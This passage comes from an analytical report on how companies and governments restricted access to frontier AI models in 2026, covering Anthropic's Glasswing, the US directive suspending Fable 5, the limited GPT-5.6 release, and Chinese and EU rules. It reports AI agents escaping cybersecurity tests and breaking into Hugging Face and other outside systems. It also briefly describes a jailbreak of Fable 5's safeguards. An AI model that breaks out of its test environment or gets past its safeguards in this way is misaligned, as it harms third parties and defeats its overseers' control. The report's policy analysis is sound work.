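If maintainers fixed 75 serious flaws in the 45 days after Glasswing began, fixing 3,900 at that pace would take 3,900/75 × 45 days, or more than six years. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. To finish before then, maintainers would have had to work 6 to 13 times as fast. This estimate is pessimistic, because many reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

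The shortage of people to fix flaws also weakens the case for very short restrictions. Access to GPT-6 Astra was restricted for five days, less than half the average time needed to fix one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a publicity success, noted that almost nothing had been patched, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That denial is hard to reconcile with the results at Mozilla, or with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details is stronger. Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were difficult to verify. They published digital fingerprints of their unreleased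 findings so that they could later prove they had them in April, but outsiders today can't judge from a fingerprint whether a flaw is serious.

A public model may have helped fix more flaws than the restricted model did in open-source code. In three weeks, businesses using Claude Security fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any customer could buy. Anthropic says the speed was largely because these businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The number of fixes isn't directly comparable with the open-source total, since Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. But for many organisations, having the staff and money to make repairs seems to have mattered more than access to the best model.

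### How well the companies chose

Supporters of company control argue that the developer knows its model best, and events in the spring of 2026 support them. In March, Anthropic wrote that its best model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A month later that was no longer true, and people outside the company could hardly have noticed the change before Anthropic did. But a company can know its model well without knowing who needs protection. Anthropic first gave access mostly to large technology companies, and it took two months to add many hospitals, water suppliers and power companies. Officials who already regulate those industries might have thought of them sooner.

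Companies can also act fast. Anthropic approved a researcher in an afternoon, and OpenAI stopped a release without having to hold a hearing. An agency bound by ordinary procedure would struggle to act that quickly. A company can make a bad decision just as fast, and its customers may not hear about it.

Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, was persuaded by the argument that restricting access gave defenders time to make repairs. He thought the risks credible and called the restriction "a reasonable trade-off". Mozilla's 271 repairs support that view. But defenders had only seven months. By November, Epoch AI's researchers were attacking recent versions of Firefox with a model that anyone could download. Well-staffed organisations could do a lot in that time, but volunteer projects could do much less. Anthropic's $4 million in donations was small compared with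 the $100 million it offered in use of its model.

Competition helped some of the organisations that Anthropic left out. By September a hospital that had not got into Glasswing could apply to Google, whose programme was more than three times as large and gave healthcare priority. Prices also fell, with Mythos 5.2 costing about a third as much as Mythos Preview did. But the companies have similar requirements, including proof of identity, strong login security and a legitimate defensive purpose, so an applicant who can't meet one of them is likely to be turned down by every company.

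The restrictions also left a great deal of power with the companies. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held powerful means of attacking almost every well-known software project. The article added that thieves had a much stronger reason to steal Anthropic's model weights. Choosing the partners more fairly would solve neither problem, because the developer would still have the model.

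### Konwinski's objection

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, raised a more basic objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in the summer of 2026. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he objects to the assumption that the answer is to let a few companies decide who may work with the best models and what research they may do.

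Konwinski's main example is a policy that let Anthropic secretly weaken its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski faults the decision less than Anthropic's belief that "the decision was theirs to make".

Konwinski also argues that closed access makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If AI could endanger the species, he argues, more researchers should be studying it. Yet universities, where much of the underlying science began, have little access to the best systems, and scientists who want to work on them increasingly have to join one of the companies. He contrasts this with the early internet, whose designers chose open standards that let anyone build on it without permission.

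Glasswing restricted a dangerous ability publicly and for a stated reason, whereas the secret policy protected Anthropic from competitors. The secret policy shows that a company trusted to restrict access for safety can use the same control for commercial advantage. Its reversal also shows that public criticism can work if people find out about the policy.

The comparison with the internet is weaker, because an open standard for sending messages did not let an amateur produce a working attack overnight. Konwinski's account of safety as the correction of mistakes also fits some kinds of research better than others. Outsiders who study why a model misbehaves may well make it safer, but they don't all need a version that will write attacks on hospital software. The October rules are meant to make a similar distinction, although they depend partly on whether applicants belong to an organisation.

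Konwinski proposes a research commons rather than asking companies to publish everything. The commons would be an institution shared by universities, industry and the public, with enough computing power and money to work at the frontier. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to methods those companies had overlooked. It would also need state-of-the-art models, and unless it could train its own, it would have to ask those who already control access to them. Because its computing power would be limited, it would have to turn some researchers away.

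## What happened when the US government stepped in?

For about three weeks in April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Then it proposed adding about 70 companies, to bring the total to roughly 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. The public learned of this only from newspapers quoting an unnamed official.

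Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, twice as many as it had first proposed. The objection therefore delayed the expansion by at most about a month. It isn't clear whether officials approved the longer list.

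The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year, talks over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models in classified work had broken down, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Despite this, other agencies were testing Mythos.

### Executive Order 14409

In early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting every new AI model before it went on sale. Some officials wanted the government to get only a first look at each model, with no power to block it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Around the same time, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models. OpenAI and Anthropic already allowed this, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach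 to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

President Trump put off signing an early version of the order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. Drafts had given the government 90 days with a new model. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying a release. He understood the order to cover only models that were a large step forward in cyber abilities, as Mythos was, and not routine new versions.

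Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose trusted partners. The 30 days end when those partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it before the public does, so a developer could follow the order and still keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days. The order also contains no procedure for resolving disagreements, such as when government testers think a model is too dangerous to release and its developer doesn't.

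The order's best-known sentence is a disclaimer stating that the section on frontier models does not authorise anyone to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves the powers Congress has already given to agencies, so an agency with its own legal authority over a model could still use that authority. A further clause prevents anyone from relying on the order to sue the government, so a company can't go to court merely because officials ignored the disclaimer.

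The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, saw gaps in the voluntary design. Its paper *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a major developer might decline to take part or that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. It also noted that storing sensitive details about many companies' models on federal computers would give attackers a new target.

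### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

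Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a written directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

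Americans could legally have kept using Fable 5, but the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off everyone's access to the model by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

The government has not published the directive or named the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips or chip-making machines to particular Chinese buyers. It had never before used one to bar all foreigners, wherever they are, from using a product.

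### The security flaw

Sacks gave the government's side the next day. He wrote that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who got past the guardrails had the cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past them, and officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly", only after Amodei refused, and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon that needed regulation. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

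Semafor's sources gave another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic did not deny that someone might have found a jailbreak, but objected that the technique was narrow, amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and worked no better than what other models on sale could do. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who agreed that the response was out of proportion, since the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day.

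Anthropic later tested its claim. In one case, Fable 5 had found a flaw and also written code that showed how to exploit it. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that US export rules could not stop foreigners from using.

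These results are strong evidence that the reported technique added little danger, but weaker evidence about later techniques. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, and the government could reasonably worry about one. But as Anthropic pointed out, banning every model that might someday be jailbroken would stop all frontier releases. The government did not follow such a rule either, since it let the same underlying model return less than three weeks later.

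The directive was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal can misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign one, and some of the engineers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards were foreigners. Officials used a rule based on nationality because export control was the power they had. Just Security's analysis argued that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no tool except private orders to individual companies.

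### How access returned

Negotiations took two weeks. The reporter Hayden Field noted that makers of goods with both civilian and military uses can usually follow something like a checklist, but Anthropic and the department had to work out how export rules applied to an AI model. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) collects Field's account and other reporting from those weeks.

Mythos 5 became available again first, although it was the more dangerous of the two models. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 named US agencies and companies, including their foreign staff. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after public access had ended.

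Under conditions Lutnick set, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to keep searching for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The word usually refers to whether a model behaves as people intend. Lutnick did not explain which interests he meant or how anyone had measured Fable's alignment with them.

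### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Next, the White House's cyber office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI had planned to put the model on open sale at the end of June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Both offices advise on policy and do not issue licences.

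OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on who chose them. Axios' source described the partners as approved by the government, but OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had told the government about their participation. If OpenAI only informed officials, it conceded much less than if it let them decide who got the model.

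The company publicly disagreed, saying it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company had judged that the strongest version, Sol, fell short of "critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

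CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the company to go ahead. OpenAI announced the wider launch that night and released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that all testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary.

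Within two weeks of the June directive, the government also restricted GPT-5.6, the main product of OpenAI, which was on better terms with it than Anthropic was. That makes revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, a suspected motive for the directive, a poorer explanation of the policy as a whole. Officials did treat the two firms differently, but OpenAI had cooperated before its launch, whereas Anthropic had refused to withdraw a product already on sale.

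### Gold Eagle

The June order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon taking part. According to the White House's launch statement (2026), the clearinghouse receives reports of flaws from industry, decides which are most urgent, reduces duplicate scanning and helps organisations fix them. CyberScoop reported that officials planned to use closed models, including Mythos, to search for more flaws.

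A few days later, CNBC reported that unnamed sources expected Gold Eagle to have a much larger role, deciding which organisations could join the early release of a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI would then need the government's agreement before admitting a partner to Glasswing or Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, treated this as already in force. The White House denied this and again told reporters that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026).

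The published documents support the White House on this point. Neither the executive order nor the launch statement gives the clearinghouse any role in choosing a model's users. The companies' later actions also count against the strongest version of CNBC's report. Under its October rules, Anthropic reviews applications with the government only in the highest tier, so the government has a say over the most sensitive uses, but apparently not over the whole list.

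### The unpublished framework

Trump had given officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. On 4 August they showed it to invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them the public would not see it. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

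Some of the framework's contents leaked. It exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Three sources told Axios that companies would host a model under review in a secure environment, and that their own employees could make only limited use of it for 30 days, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026).

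If that last detail is accurate, the framework goes well beyond the executive order, which doesn't mention a company's use of its own model. The limit on employees would reduce the developer's head start just as officials began to examine the model.

The exemption for open models is harder to understand as a security measure. Since nobody can recall published weights, a review before release would matter more for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Officials have not explained the exemption, but it makes more sense if they believed open models were too weak to reach the threshold or didn't want to burden American developers competing with free Chinese models.

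People in the industry told Semafor for *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that some companies outside the August meeting might stay out of the review only because they knew too little about it. By September, many large corporate customers wanted to become trusted partners and so get new models before the public, but people outside the administration were confused about how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The administration had not published criteria for joining the list.

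The framework was still secret on 13 October. That day, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asked which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). No public version was known to exist at the start of December. The government is not known to have taken another model off the market since June.

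### Is this de facto licensing?

Soon after the June directive, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, used the same phrase about the August framework.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government now licenses AI models in practice. He concedes that no single step created this system. But the government showed in June that it could remove a model from sale, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted limits it openly disliked. Conner sees the June directive as a standing threat to every developer. He argues that, backed by this threat, the administration now sets the standards a model must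 meet and decides who gets it early and when the public gets it, without a law from Congress.

The June directive was licensing in the ordinary sense. The government told Anthropic that it needed an export licence, and later that it no longer did. GPT-5.6 is the better test of de facto licensing, in which developers wait for permission that no law requires.

OpenAI's conduct fits that description closely. It wanted to sell a finished model and thought the risk acceptable, but it held the model back until officials had finished their tests. It described the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", but a company that felt free to ignore the request could have just released the model. An administration official had told Axios in June that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's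 later statement that companies decide for themselves.

Other facts weaken Conner's argument. AI companies were giving the government early access to their models under President Biden, when nobody had threatened them with export controls, so cooperation alone doesn't prove fear. Anthropic told officials about Fable 5 but launched it without waiting for approval, which suggests that no licensing system existed on 9 June. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to help design a process that it would have to follow for years. The review of GPT-5.6 was short, and under Sacks's reading of the order, most new models wouldn't be reviewed at all.

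Even a narrow and fast system can be a licensing system if companies can't safely refuse to take part. The only known refusal since the order was Anthropic's on 12 June, and the directive arrived less than five hours after the 90-minute warning. It would be more informative if a developer declined a review in advance, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences, but no company is known to have tried this. On the evidence of June and July, "de facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the two strongest American models. For OpenAI, taking part was more voluntary in law than in practice.

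It is much harder to tell whether the description still fits. The August framework may let a company decline without penalty, which would greatly weaken Conner's charge. Or it may make the practice of June and July routine. Outsiders don't know the threshold for review, whether officials can veto a trusted partner or ever have, or whether they apply the same terms to every company. If a developer postpones a model now, its customers can't tell whether it did so by choice.

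There is a reasonable argument for keeping part of the framework secret. A detailed description of the government's cyber tests could show attackers which abilities officials fear most, and developers could train their models to do well on a published test without making them safer. But these reasons don't apply to deadlines, the grounds for refusing a partner or the consequences of staying out, all of which the government could publish without revealing the tests.

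Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. On the night it lost Fable 5, Anthropic similarly supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process, but complained that it had received no such process.

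### What the restrictions achieved for security

The clearest result is a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it with the government's help, and it now blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The gain is probably small, because weaker models could already do what the technique made Fable 5 do. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, which makes the original emergency look less urgent.

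The dispute's more useful result in the long run may be a shared scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to do this on 12 June, but Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. Officials and companies could still disagree about a jailbreak, but they would be judging it by the same criteria.

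It is not known how much the delay to GPT-5.6 helped. OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. CAISI's tests may have found something those attempts missed, but neither CAISI nor OpenAI has published a result. The 13 days may also have helped the partners fix their own software. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about that long to fix on average, but only around 20 companies had GPT-5.6 during the delay.

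Gold Eagle could help with a harder problem, the shortage of people to fix flaws in open-source software. A clearinghouse that removes duplicate reports and puts the worst flaws first would save maintainers time. The White House gave no figures for flaws found or fixed when it announced the programme, so there is no way yet to compare it with Glasswing.

The security writer Bruce Schneier doubted in June that restricting a single model would help, since all models were becoming more capable. The analyst Ben Thompson argued from the same trend that if Mythos was not powerful enough to justify drastic action, one of its successors would be. Thompson has a point about the need for some way to intervene, but the June intervention achieved so little because, as Schneier's objection suggests, rival models could already do what the Amazon report described.

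Controls on release also do not address dangers that arise before release. In July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar intrusions by its own models. The evaluator METR found that the OpenAI agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity test. Because they were not serving customers, neither an export order nor a list of trusted partners would have stopped them.

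## How do other governments control access?

The US government improvised its restrictions on frontier models in 2026, whereas China and the European Union had already passed laws on AI services and models. China's government decides which AI services the public may use at home, and in October 2026 it proposed a second system to control which technology may leave the country. The EU's law lets officials question AI companies, test their models and fine them. Most other countries have no frontier developer and depend on companies that answer to Washington or Beijing.

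### China's register of AI services

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot, or any other generative AI service able to sway public opinion or mobilise people, must first file it with the state. The company must also pass a security assessment. It applies through its local internet authority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the Cyberspace Administration of China keeps the national list. China built this system out of older rules, which the law firm Han Kun says have required filing and a security assessment since 2022 for recommendation algorithms with the same influence over opinion.

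Much of the assessment is about politics. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, AI-generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state or undermine national unity. A technical standard published in 2024 turned this into a test. The company draws up at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested. The company also draws up questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. When reporters tried DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, for example, it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

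The regulator approves many services. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter local registration, which is enough for products that run on a model already on the national list. These products must show users the model's name and filing number.

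The list is also growing faster. The regulator added 48 services in January and February 2026 and 133 in September and October. The list held 748 services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the regulator added 497 over the next ten months. These numbers don't measure how strict the regulator is, because its notice doesn't say how many services it rejected.

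A single regulator can control access even when there are many suppliers. A Chinese user who dislikes one chatbot's answers about history can switch to any of more than a thousand others, but all of them have had to satisfy the same regulator.

### Beijing's plan to restrict exports

In the early summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, including unreleased ones. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, noted that officials had no timetable and might not adopt anything. Officials also considered treating the theft or leaking of a company's AI as a national security offence. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) linked the talks to Washington's control over models such as Mythos and concluded that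 Beijing wanted "a similar function".

The ministry published a draft on 16 October, together with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue that China uses to ban or restrict exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that nobody could export and 17 that would need a licence.

The ban would cover AI that writes malicious code, alters it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, military or government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence only if it met certain benchmarks, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). These two kinds of AI will be hard to separate because one model can do both. Mythos Preview, for example, confirmed the flaws it found by writing working attacks on them.

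A company would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or design if the model met any of three conditions. One condition is training with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California's vetoed SB 1047. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examined which models each condition would catch. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest used about a fifth of that amount.

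The size threshold is more likely to matter. A model with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) would need a licence. Four Chinese models were already that big, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The threshold will therefore apply to more models over time unless the ministry raises it.

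The remaining condition gives officials the most discretion. It applies to models in the global top ten on measures that include performance, safety, training efficiency and the number of requests a model receives. The draft doesn't specify which ranking to use. Rankings often disagree, so officials could probably find one that places almost any well-known Chinese model in the top ten.

A smaller model could need a licence because of its training data. The draft restricts models trained on "important data", which the internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note an exception for models whose training data include no more than 0.1% important data, if the company also meets other safety conditions.

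How much all this would affect a foreign customer depends on how the customer gets the model. The Commerce Ministry explained the distinctions in answers to reporters' questions:

| How a restricted Chinese model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or interface that the company runs | Not an export of the model |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
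| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The June directive against Anthropic was harsher than the Chinese draft in one respect, because it barred foreigners from using two models even through Anthropic's own service. The Chinese draft restricts the transfer of the technology itself but not that kind of use.

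The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, although public comment had closed on 15 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the list. Registration is not a licence, and it doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and licensing deals abroad, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an obvious reason to pick cases that went smoothly.

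Companies have nevertheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before releasing them. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft may not be the only reason for these changes. Z.ai was already reviewing its GLM-5.3 model for security and warning organisations about flaws before it published the weights in August. Alibaba may simply earn more from a model that customers can't run themselves. Still, OpenAI did something similar in June, when it adjusted a release to suit officials before any law required it.

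ChinaTalk noticed that the draft also gives developers of very large models a reason to publish them before the rules become final, because technology that is already public would escape the controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft mainly as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models if it wanted to, which seems about right. The automatic licences are generous, but officials could switch to case-by-case review next year.

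### The EU's AI Act

The EU mostly has to regulate models that other people build. Its main tool is the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The Commission's AI Office can first demand information and documents from a developer. If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give the evaluators access. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20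 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) explains. The Act as adopted presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold has the same weakness as SB 1047's, but a developer can calculate in advance whether it will exceed it. Under the American executive order, a developer has to ask because the threshold is classified.

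Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. The American order does not allow lawsuits based on it. The Commission has a power written specifically for removing a model from the market, whereas the Commerce Department had to adapt export rules to remove Fable 5.

So far the Commission is known to have used only the mildest of its powers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, met the Act's scientific panel, which includes Yoshua Bengio, to discuss the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Each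 company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

The next step would be formal proceedings, which officials planned for December but might postpone until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. By early December the Commission had imposed no sanctions on either company.

The case may depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept the official's reading, the EU will have some power over dangers that arise before a release, but if they reject it, the Commission will have spent months on a case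 outside its authority.

The European procedure is slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, so formal proceedings would begin five or six months later, whereas the US government had Fable 5 offline three days after its release. A six-month procedure would be of little use against a model that was dangerous at release, unless the Commission could persuade the developer to act voluntarily. Although the law is published, not every case under it is public. Bloomberg's sources asked not to be named because the information was confidential.

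Outside testing is another weak point. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate access" developers are asked to give evaluators. Developers are also reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. A fine may overcome that reluctance, but it could have political consequences, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

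The EU can keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but it has no comparable power to obtain a model that the US government won't let Europeans use.

### What the rest of the world lost in June

Foreign and American users both lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. But Washington let named US organisations use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls on foreign organisations.

Most people lost little in practice, because OpenAI still sold a model almost as good. Governments had more reason to worry about the precedent. RUSI observed that the United States had shown it could cut its allies off from a frontier model overnight. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive and other company heads at the G7 summit in Évian a few days later, but they did not discuss the directive, and the meeting produced nothing definite.

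Some governments and firms were already trying to depend less on American models. The European Commission had announced a package on technological sovereignty, with proposals for open-source software and more cloud computing in Europe. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would help design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Both plans were probably in preparation before the directive, which strengthened the case for them. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February. Microsoft had promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe.

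Few of these projects would replace a frontier model soon. The Economist argues that a state-backed attempt to catch up with the American leaders would be doomed, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion and a rival that spent much less would not be credible. It also cites Quaero, a competitor to Google that the French and German governments announced in 2005 and that hardly anyone remembers.

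### Security or advantage?

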